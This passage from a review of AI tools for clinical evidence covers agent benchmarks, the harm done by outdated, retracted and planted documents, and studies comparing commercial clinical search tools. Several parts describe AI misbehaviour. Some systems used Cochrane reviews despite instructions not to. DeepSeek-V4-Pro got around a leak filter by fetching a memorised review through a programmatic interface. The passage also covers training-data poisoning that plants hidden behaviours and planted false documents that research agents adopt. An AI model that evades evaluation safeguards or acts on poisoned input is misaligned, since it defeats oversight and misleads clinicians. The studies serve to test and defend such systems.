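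The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, so high scores are possible. A second team of experts working independently would probably stress other outcomes and score well below that. Nobody has measured how far below, so the gap between an agent and a human expert is unknown.

#### Keeping the answer out of reach

Cochrane publishes its reviews online, so an agent with web access could find the review and paraphrase it. The instructions told the systems not to use Cochrane reviews, but some did so anyway. Jung and colleagues therefore put a filter between the agents and their search tools. The filter removed any search result that

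- came from a Cochrane website
- had "Cochrane" or the review's title in its heading
- appeared after the review, since later papers might repeat its conclusion.

It also blocked any web page that contained the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a check of 150 tool outputs, the filter caught 96% to 100% of the leaks, depending on the tool, and every copy of the reviews themselves. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the filter. It had memorised a review's permanent identifier in training and used it to fetch the article from Europe PMC, a literature database, through an interface meant for programs. The researchers then closed that route.

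For five of the six systems whose tool use the researchers counted, the filter removed something in 50–82% of Google searches and 18–32% of all tool calls.

#### With and without tools

The table gives the average *F₁* for each system. The deep research agents always search, so they have no score without tools.

| System | No tools | Tools | Tools, with the review filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
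| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.228 | 0.389 | 0.248 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Tools improved most models' scores, often by a wide margin, when the models could retrieve the finished review. When the review was filtered out but the models could still search the underlying studies, the six that were also tested without tools all scored within 0.05 of their closed-book results.

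This may mean that agents cannot yet turn a set of trials into a conclusion, but the comparison also favours models that answer from memory. Many Cochrane reviews update older ones, and a model may have learned the previous version in training, where no filter applies. The agents also had far fewer resources than the reviewers, who can spend more than two years on a Cochrane review. They could search the full text only of open-access papers, and a small model condensed the web pages they opened. o3-deep-research used its tools about 15 times per question, at a cost of roughly 78 cents.

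Newer models do somewhat better. In September 2026 the researchers tested seven of them, with the filter on, using 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Some of these reviews may have appeared before the newest models finished training, which would have inflated the scores.

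#### Contradictions

In the filtered test, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the conclusions from the systems in the main test contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, depending on the system. This range is a weaker indicator of quality than it seems, because some systems wrote much more than others.

| System | Facts per conclusion | Facts that contradict the review (%) | Conclusions with at least one (%) |
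|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53 | 4.5 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 | 4.5 | 73.9 |
| o3-deep-research | 30 | 6.3 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 6.3 | 61.2 |
| DR Tulu (small open agent) | 16 | 5.3 | 44.8 |

DR Tulu wrote the fewest facts. It had the lowest share of conclusions with a contradiction and also the lowest *F₁* of any system in the main test, 0.145. Across all systems and settings in that test, 3.6% to 8.4% of individual facts contradicted the review.

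Tools did not reliably reduce these errors. The share of conclusions containing a contradiction rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 56.7% without tools to 60.8% with tools and 73.9% with the filter on. For Gemini 3 Pro, it fell from 70.1% to 62.7% and 61.2%.

The contradiction rate of 5% per fact is a concern because Jung and colleagues read 30 conclusions closely and found that some of the errors concerned the main finding.

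In one case, o3-deep-research reported that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The Cochrane reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count the agent's statement as reversing the effect. Both statements could be true, since the agent's covers only one kind of operation, but a doctor who had asked about surgery in general would get the wrong answer.

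The other common errors concerned certainty and detail. Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The reviewers had found the evidence on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and rated its certainty low to very low. The agent seems to have treated an effect on risk factors as an effect on the disease. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro wrote that programmes for young children with obesity consistently improve activity, diet and knowledge. The reviewers had written only that the programmes may slightly improve quality of life.

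To find out where such errors begin, the researchers read the complete logs of 20 runs. In 18, the agent made errors while synthesising the evidence. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment works, even when they had retrieved the Cochrane review itself. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Only six logs showed errors in searching or in choosing sources, such as preferring older studies to newer and better ones. The sample is small, and the count probably understates search failures, because a trial that an agent never found leaves little trace in its log.

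### What a researcher can hand over

If a recent Cochrane review exists, an agent helps most by finding it. The researcher should then read the reviewers' conclusion herself, because agents that had retrieved the review still overstated its certainty.

If no review exists, an agent's list of candidate trials is a good start. A researcher can quickly check each entry against her own inclusion rules, but she will still need to search databases herself for trials the agent missed.

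Agents answer questions about a single paper well when they have that paper, but some invented effect sizes when they wrote about many papers at once. A user could ask for a table with one row per trial and an exact quote beside each number, so that a program can check the quotes against the papers.

Readers of an agent's summary should judge the certainty of the evidence themselves. They can catch a wrong dose or number of patients by checking the source page, but a rating such as "high-quality evidence" covers the whole set of studies, including any the agent did not find.

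## Outdated, retracted and false documents

Even when a search finds a document on the right question and the model reports and cites it accurately, the answer will be wrong if the document is wrong. Suppose the maker of the kidney patient's antibiotic lowered the dose for severe kidney failure last year, but the hospital's corpus still holds the old label. The system would give the old dose with a genuine citation, and a doctor who opened the label would find the same number there. This differs from retrieving an irrelevant passage, because the old label addresses the doctor's question, and from a real disagreement between studies, because the correct dose is settled.

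### Superseded guidance

Medical organisations regularly withdraw their own advice. The European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan from its 2025 guideline after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer (*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, 2026). A corpus that kept the previous edition would still contain the recommendations for the drug.

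Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured what such a document does to a model that already knows the current advice. They collected 317 reversals from dated official sources, 87 of them medical and the rest from law, software and the rules of online platforms. Their measure takes only the questions a model answers correctly without documents:

$$P=\frac{\text{questions it then gets wrong after reading an outdated document}}{\text{questions it gets right without documents}}$$

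*P* is the share *d* of spoiled answers from the matched comparisons, but measured with a document chosen to be out of date. When the prompt only presented the document, *P* was 37% for a Qwen model and 30% for a Llama model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over what they knew, as many RAG prompts do, *P* rose to 75% and 66%. Stronger models did no better. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the medical questions correctly from memory, but it got 74 of those 83 questions wrong when given one outdated document.

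These rates show how much harm one old document can do but not how often such harm occurs. Each document was a short recommendation without the surrounding text of a real guideline, and a real search would often return newer passages as well.

Adding a date to the document helped little. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the advice was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

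Closed-book models also give outdated advice. Without documents, all 12 models in the study were nearly perfect on reversals that predated their training by years. On recent reversals, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and the smallest Qwen model 61%. Reading the current document would correct most of these errors, because the models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

### Retracted papers

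When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its support for the findings but usually leaves the text online with a notice. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, twice as many as in 2020, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. A system that indexes the text without the notice will treat the paper like any other.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. The papers included the 1998 study that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper had been retracted, and why.

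| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers it included in overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three are products for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools may search fixed databases that miss later retractions, but their test could not confirm this. The last column also makes some tools look better than they are, since a tool may leave out a retracted paper it never found. The same problem affects *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying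 which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek's low figure is weak evidence that it recognises retractions.

Models without search also often fail to recognize retracted articles. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They misclassified only 28 of 34,070 sound articles as retracted, so they seem to answer "not retracted" almost by default.

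Their training data may be part of the reason. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a checked sample of these, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. Not all of these papers are false, because journals also retract for plagiarism or duplicate publication. But a model trained on the collection would usually have no way to learn that a paper had been retracted.

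### Invented and misleading pages

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screen light. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper stated that it was entirely made up. By April 2024, answers from Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and answers from Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

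Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that the chatbots went through conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations before suggesting the disease she had invented. A peer-reviewed article then cited the disease, which she thinks made it look more credible to the models. According to Futurism, ChatGPT later told the journal Nature that the condition was probably made up, but said a few days afterwards that it was real.

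Osmanovic Thunström designed the test to show how web text enters training data. For systems that search the web, such as Copilot, live search seems a more likely route, because the answers appeared within months. The name was new, so a search for it could return only her team's pages and those that repeated them. A question about a common antibiotic would return thousands of other pages.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested models on 27 questions about general treatments and 22 about COVID-19, all of which have reliable web pages. Assessors had marked real pages as accurate or misleading, and each model received one page at a time. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the medical evidence.

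| Document supplied | GPT-5, general | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Accurate page | 98.7 | 98.2 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Misleading page | 43.4 | 37.7 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
| Text written by a model to support the wrong answer | 2.6 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 19.2 |

A misleading page roughly halved the models' accuracy on questions about general treatments but reduced it much less on questions about COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more carefully on COVID-19 because misinformation about it was widespread. There were few questions, so the scores without documents are imprecise, but the drops on general treatments are far too large to be due to chance.

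The closed-book models did worse when the question assumed the wrong answer, as when a patient says that a doctor recommended a useless remedy. Such questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on general treatments from 88.9% to 66.7%. With an accurate page, its accuracy on them was 93.0%, so good documents can protect a model from a user's mistake.

### Documents placed on purpose

The last row of the table above shows how deliberately misleading text can affect a model that reads it. Such text may easily reach a model when few other pages cover the subject. UNB's *AI chatbots* reports that the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote on his own website that he was the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist in the world. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating it as fact.

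Multi-step research agents might catch a false document because they read many others. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* on 100 general research tasks, not specifically medical ones. For each task, they chose a false conclusion, had a model write documents supporting it, and added these to the agents' search results without posting anything online. They tested two open research frameworks, each with three language models, and counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

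| Misleading documents available | Reports that adopted the false conclusion (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 61.0 |
| 5 | 58.3 |

One false document caused nearly all the damage. Its position in the search results made almost no difference, but its timing did. With three documents, the rate was about 40% when they were present from the start and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Later searches can correct a false claim that the agent finds early, but there is little chance of this when the claim appears just before writing.

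Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. It received the documents as the user's own files, which may have made them seem more trustworthy than web pages.

The researchers kept only documents that all five models had classified as misleading when asked to check them, so this doesn't show that models are good at spotting false documents in general. It does show that an agent can adopt a claim that the same model would reject if asked to check it. The 54.7% is not an estimate of how often reports go wrong in practice, because a real planted page would also have to rank highly enough in a search for the agent to find it.

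### False content in training data

False text can also reach a model during training. In a Nature Medicine study summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by placing false medical text in a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the team leader's hospital system, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data, about ten words per million, significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. Common medical benchmarks did not reveal which models had been trained on the false text.

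The number of false documents in a model's training data may matter more than their share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size they trained, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They planted hidden behaviours, not false medical facts, so the number needed to teach a model a wrong dose may be different.

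Errors from training are much harder to trace than errors from retrieved documents. Gracia compared a legal model trained on uncorrected European Union laws with its base model and found that the legal model was no more likely to prefer the uncorrected passages. Gracia knew that the training data contained an error but could not show that the data had caused the model's answers. A closed-book model that learned a false dose gives no source for it, and the error usually lasts until the developer retrains the model.

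If a RAG system gives a false dose, someone can open the cited page and remove it from the corpus, and the next answer can be right. A new page can also change the answer within a day, whereas it cannot affect a closed-book model until the next round of training. Removing one page may not be enough. The preprint server took down the bixonimania papers, but other articles had already mentioned the disease.

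### Defences

A system that searches only approved guidelines cannot retrieve a hoax from a blog, but it can retrieve outdated advice. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system built on guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). *MDIA* (2026) cites results for a NICE system in which 99.5% of what the answers stated came from the retrieved text, and unsafe responses fell by 67%. The 99.5% figure would be just as high if the guidelines were out of date. The researchers downloaded their guidelines on 16 July 2025, and a hospital using that copy today would miss every later change.

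**Retraction checks.** A program can look up each paper in Retraction Watch, a database of retractions distributed by Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Coverage looks good, since another open database, OpenAlex, had flagged 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier. But the sample excluded more recent retractions, and *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) points out that retrieval systems depend on how publishers label withdrawn work. A lookup would also miss a review that looks sound but pooled results from a retracted trial.

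*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring research agents on this:

$$R_a=1-\frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{all citations that support a claim}}$$

An agent that cites 20 papers, one of them retracted, scores 0.95. The score would be the same whether the retracted paper supplied a background detail or the main result, so a high score doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion.

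Ahmed and colleagues tested a program that ranked passages by date as well as relevance, in searches that returned one current and two outdated documents. It reduced the share of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit nearly vanished when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. Recency is also a crude guide, because a five-year-old drug label may still be in force and a week-old blog post may repeat a withdrawn dose.

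Labelling a document as superseded seems to work better. When Gracia showed five models an original legal passage beside its correction, they chose the correction 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each passage carried its date and a label saying which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. This was an easy test on law, but the result is consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that large models use an explicit end date well. For medical guidelines, someone would still have to record when each one stopped applying.

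A system can also filter its search to include only randomised trials and systematic reviews. That would have excluded the bixonimania blog posts, but it would still let through a retracted randomised trial unless the system also checks for retractions. The filter should rely on the study type recorded in a database, not on how the text reads, because agents in Zhu and colleagues' tests adopted false conclusions more often from documents styled as research papers (61.0%) than from those styled as social media posts (37.5%).

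**Detecting planted text.** *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tested a detector outside medicine. With five retrieved documents, it caught 88% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless ones. With ten documents, it caught 99% but wrongly flagged 58%. If planted text affected one case in 1,000, even the five-document setting would produce about 150 false alarms for every planted case it caught.

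Amirshahi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 could stay accurate when reliable documents appeared alongside misleading ones. Zhu and colleagues tested two ways to make one of their research frameworks compare sources, using the same three models. Without either defence, 60% to 76% of the framework's reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. This fell to between 37% and 57% when a prompt told the agent to confirm important claims with independent sources, and to between 20% and 58% when a second agent checked the finished report. With both defences the range was 15% to 62%, and one model did worse than with either alone.

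The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation. Checking the kidney patient's dose against the regulator's current label would avoid this, because the label comes from outside the hospital's corpus. Counting agreeing sources would not be enough, because the journal article that cited bixonimania only repeated the invented preprints.

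## Search tools that doctors use

A doctor with the kidney question would probably use a commercial search tool. OpenEvidence, a free service for US clinicians, answers medical questions within seconds and cites the literature. UpToDate Expert AI comes from Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns the reference work UpToDate. Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health offer similar tools.

Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence funds its service with advertisements from drug and device companies and licenses content from journals such as NEJM and JAMA. Clinicians sign up with the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers.

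### How widely doctors use them

The most detailed figures come from a JAMA study of 950,000 US doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries over that period, 51.9% of which concerned clinical decisions. They often asked about fields outside their specialty, where they are less likely to notice a wrong answer.

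OpenEvidence claims that almost two-thirds of US doctors actively use its tool, according to UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, cites the company's figure of more than 40% for daily use. Doximity reported in March 2026 that 74% of doctors use some kind of AI every day, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

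### What outsiders know about their design

The architectures, base models and training methods of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are not public, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) calls OpenEvidence a language model trained on medical literature, while the systematic review describes it as retrieval-augmented generation on curated sources. Both descriptions could be true, but outsiders cannot check them.

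TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes three models for everyday use that OpenEvidence released in September 2026. Osler answers in under five seconds. Sackett takes about 30 seconds, runs more rounds of searching and is more likely to ask for clarification. Snow searches in several rounds and writes a full report in about five minutes, much as a deep research agent does. Sackett may be the best choice for the kidney question because the doctor left out the creatinine clearance, and a system that asks for it doesn't have to guess.

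### The NYU Langone study

In June 2026, Nature Medicine published a comparison of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three leading general models. The senior author was Eric Oermann, who directs a health AI laboratory at NYU Langone Health in New York. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, describes its three parts:

- 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA.
- 500 tasks from HealthBench, with language models as graders.
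- 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

Three doctors rated each answer in the last part, which also included the AI Overviews in Google's search results.

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (of 100) | NYU doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
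|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overviews | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models led in all three parts, though some of the gaps were small. Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by three questions out of 500. On the NYU doctors' questions, the general models led by about 0.3 points, and their answers were not significantly safer. In written comments, the reviewers often noted that answers from OpenEvidence and Google left out content, including content relevant to safety.

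UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the NYU doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. Its overall average score was 3.17. If the reviewers gave each refusal the lowest score of 1, its other answers averaged (3.17 − 0.19)/0.81, or about 3.7, roughly level with the general models. Its low overall score could reflect its refusals more than the quality of its answers.

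### Objections and replies

OpenEvidence mainly objected that the general models had probably seen the test answers, because MedQA and HealthBench are public and can end up in training data. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, that OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on either benchmark. The journal's reviewers had also worried about the benchmarks. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* reports, from the published review history, that the researchers added the NYU doctors' questions in response. Those questions had never been public, and the general models still led on them, so contamination alone cannot explain the result.

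HealthBench's scoring is a separate problem. OpenAI created the benchmark, and its own model came first by almost nine points. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that automated graders tend to reward answers that resemble their own. OpenEvidence said that in one case it lost 20% of a score for leaving out a particular email header.

In September, OpenEvidence reported that Darwin, a research model not open to ordinary users, had answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, so Darwin answered two to six more questions correctly than they did. The company added that such tests leave out the doctor, who in practice uses the answer as an aid to judgment.

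The researchers published their scoring guide and some of the NYU doctors' questions but not the full set, and OpenEvidence objected that they had not explained how they chose the 100. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that ratings of this kind favour general models because those models are more fluent, but she still considered this part of the study the most compelling.

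OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to help build a competing product and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the hospital and journal required. Kucharski notes that some of these events were private, so outsiders cannot check the claim. An interest in a rival product could have influenced which questions the researchers chose, but it is less likely to have influenced reviewers who did not know which system they were rating.

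### Feng and colleagues

Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June. A typical question was how soon after giving birth a woman with prediabetes should repeat a blood sugar test. The researchers recruited 149 doctors from 36 states and matched them to questions in their own specialty. Each doctor saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and on each of five dimensions chose the better one or rated them about equal.

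The main measure was the win difference:

$$\text{win difference}=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

On accuracy, for example, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points. They rated the two about equal in the other 40%. The table shows each system's average win difference over its three rivals, as rated by doctors who saw the answers without citations.

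| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence led on every dimension. Its lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points when only "much better" counted as a win, so many of its wins were slight preferences. GPT-5.5 came last partly because it wrote less. It gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and when it gave the longer one, its win difference on accuracy was about zero. OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter.

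The ratings are better evidence of what doctors prefer than of which answers are true. The median doctor took 127 seconds to submit a rating, which leaves little time to check a claim. Doctors in the main analysis also judged the quality of the sources without seeing citations, so they relied on what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. When other doctors did see the citations, OpenEvidence's lead on source quality grew to 59.3 points. Its sources may be better, but citations can also reveal which product wrote an answer.

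#### Who ran the survey

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey and paid the doctors who completed it. None of the researchers works for the company, and Feng ran a preplanned analysis without knowing which system was which. One co-author, Anupam Jena, also led the JAMA study of OpenEvidence's users.

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Those who responded may well think better of the company's tool than those who didn't. Just over half of the 149 already had an account. With answers shown with and without citations combined, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the rest. Familiarity therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the lead.

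### Why the results conflict

Each study took its real questions from a platform on one side of the comparison. NYU doctors wrote theirs for a version of GPT, and the doctors in Feng and colleagues' study wrote theirs for OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions tended to be short, while the OpenEvidence ones were far longer. Doctors probably also ask each tool different kinds of questions, and each system may do best on the questions its own users have learned to ask.

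Results on HealthBench suggest that the grading method matters too. In the NYU study, language models graded answers against written criteria, and GPT-5.2 beat OpenEvidence by 25 points. Feng and colleagues had doctors compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points. OpenAI created HealthBench, so the benchmark is unlikely to favour OpenEvidence's users. But the two studies used different samples and different versions of the general models, so grading may not be the whole explanation.

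Feng and colleagues also tested model judges directly. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers the doctors had seen. The judges usually agreed with the doctors about the best system but not about the order of the rest. Four systems form six pairs. If a judge puts *C* pairs in the same order as the doctors and *D* in the opposite order, the agreement between the two rankings is

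$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{6}$$

where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Averaged over the five dimensions, *τ* was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges gave −0.067. These values exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the doctors rated Gemini and Claude almost equally accurate, and a judge that reversed those two would lose a pair over a negligible difference. Still, like the TREC results, they are a reason for people to check automated judges.

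#### Products and retrieval

Neither study shows whether searching documents helps. Feng and colleagues turned on web search for all three general models, so all four systems could search. OpenEvidence differed from the general models in its sources, instructions and answer format, and probably in its underlying model. The researchers gave the general models little guidance on the kind of answer a doctor wants, and they attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a particular group of users.

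In the NYU study, the two clinical tools and Google's AI Overviews, all of which search, had the three lowest scores on the doctors' questions. This doesn't show that searching made the answers worse, because the general models differed from those products in many other ways, whether or not they could search the web. Only a matched comparison could isolate the effect of retrieval, and for the commercial tools that would require the companies to let researchers switch off the search.

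### Eight search tools compared

Comparisons among search tools have found smaller differences. *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) put 12 questions about treatments, causes and prognosis to OpenEvidence, Undermind, Consensus, SciSpace, Elicit, MediSearch, EvidenceHunt and Scite. ChatGPT listed the medical concepts in all the answers, and the researchers sorted these concepts into must-have and nice-to-have.

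The tools did not differ significantly in their coverage of must-have concepts (p = 0.95), and none consistently covered every concept. With only 12 questions, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The list of concepts came from the tools' own answers, so a vital fact that all eight left out would not have counted against any of them. ChatGPT wrote the questions, which may be tidier than those a doctor in a hurry would ask.

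### Harmful advice

A tool with a good average rating can still, in rare cases, give a dangerous answer. The Wisconsin researchers found that OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply. The researchers reported individual mistakes but did not give an error rate.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often advice could cause serious harm. They started with 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and added ten variants of each with changes that should not affect the advice. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm it would do. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating, either for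 doing it or for leaving it out.

A July 2026 revision covers 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical search tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. The search tools made a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the other models. Giving no advice would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. The differences among the four search tools were not statistically significant, although Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence. The two companies were suing each other at the time and settled in October (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

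More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The overall score reflects this by giving mild, moderate and severe actions weights of 1, 8 and 24. If a case calls for one action of severe importance, two moderate and eight mild, the total weight is 24 + 16 + 8 = 48. An answer that misses only the severe action then covers half the weight, even though it includes ten of the eleven actions.

A program graded the answers and agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. But it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The rates therefore measure what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly, not how many patients come to harm. Wu and colleagues did not check citations or include UpToDate Expert AI in the study.

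Their results also help explain the conflict between the NYU study and Feng and colleagues:

- A prompt asking for complete advice improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse. The clinical tools still led under every prompt, so better instructions could probably narrow OpenEvidence's lead but might not remove it.
- Clinical products scored lower when people typed in the questions than when a program sent them directly to the companies' systems. The NYU researchers typed theirs, while Feng and colleagues used the direct route. Wu and colleagues ran the two kinds of test on different dates, so updates to the products could also explain the gap.

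The second point matters to a doctor, who types her questions too.

Another safety test covered triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, gave OpenEvidence 60 short cases and found that its mistakes tended towards caution. ChatGPT Health, a product for patients, had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies in the same test. According to Kucharski, OpenAI objected that the test required a multiple-choice answer and allowed no follow-up questions, and that about 85% of the worrying results came from a single scenario.

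### Doctors who use the tools

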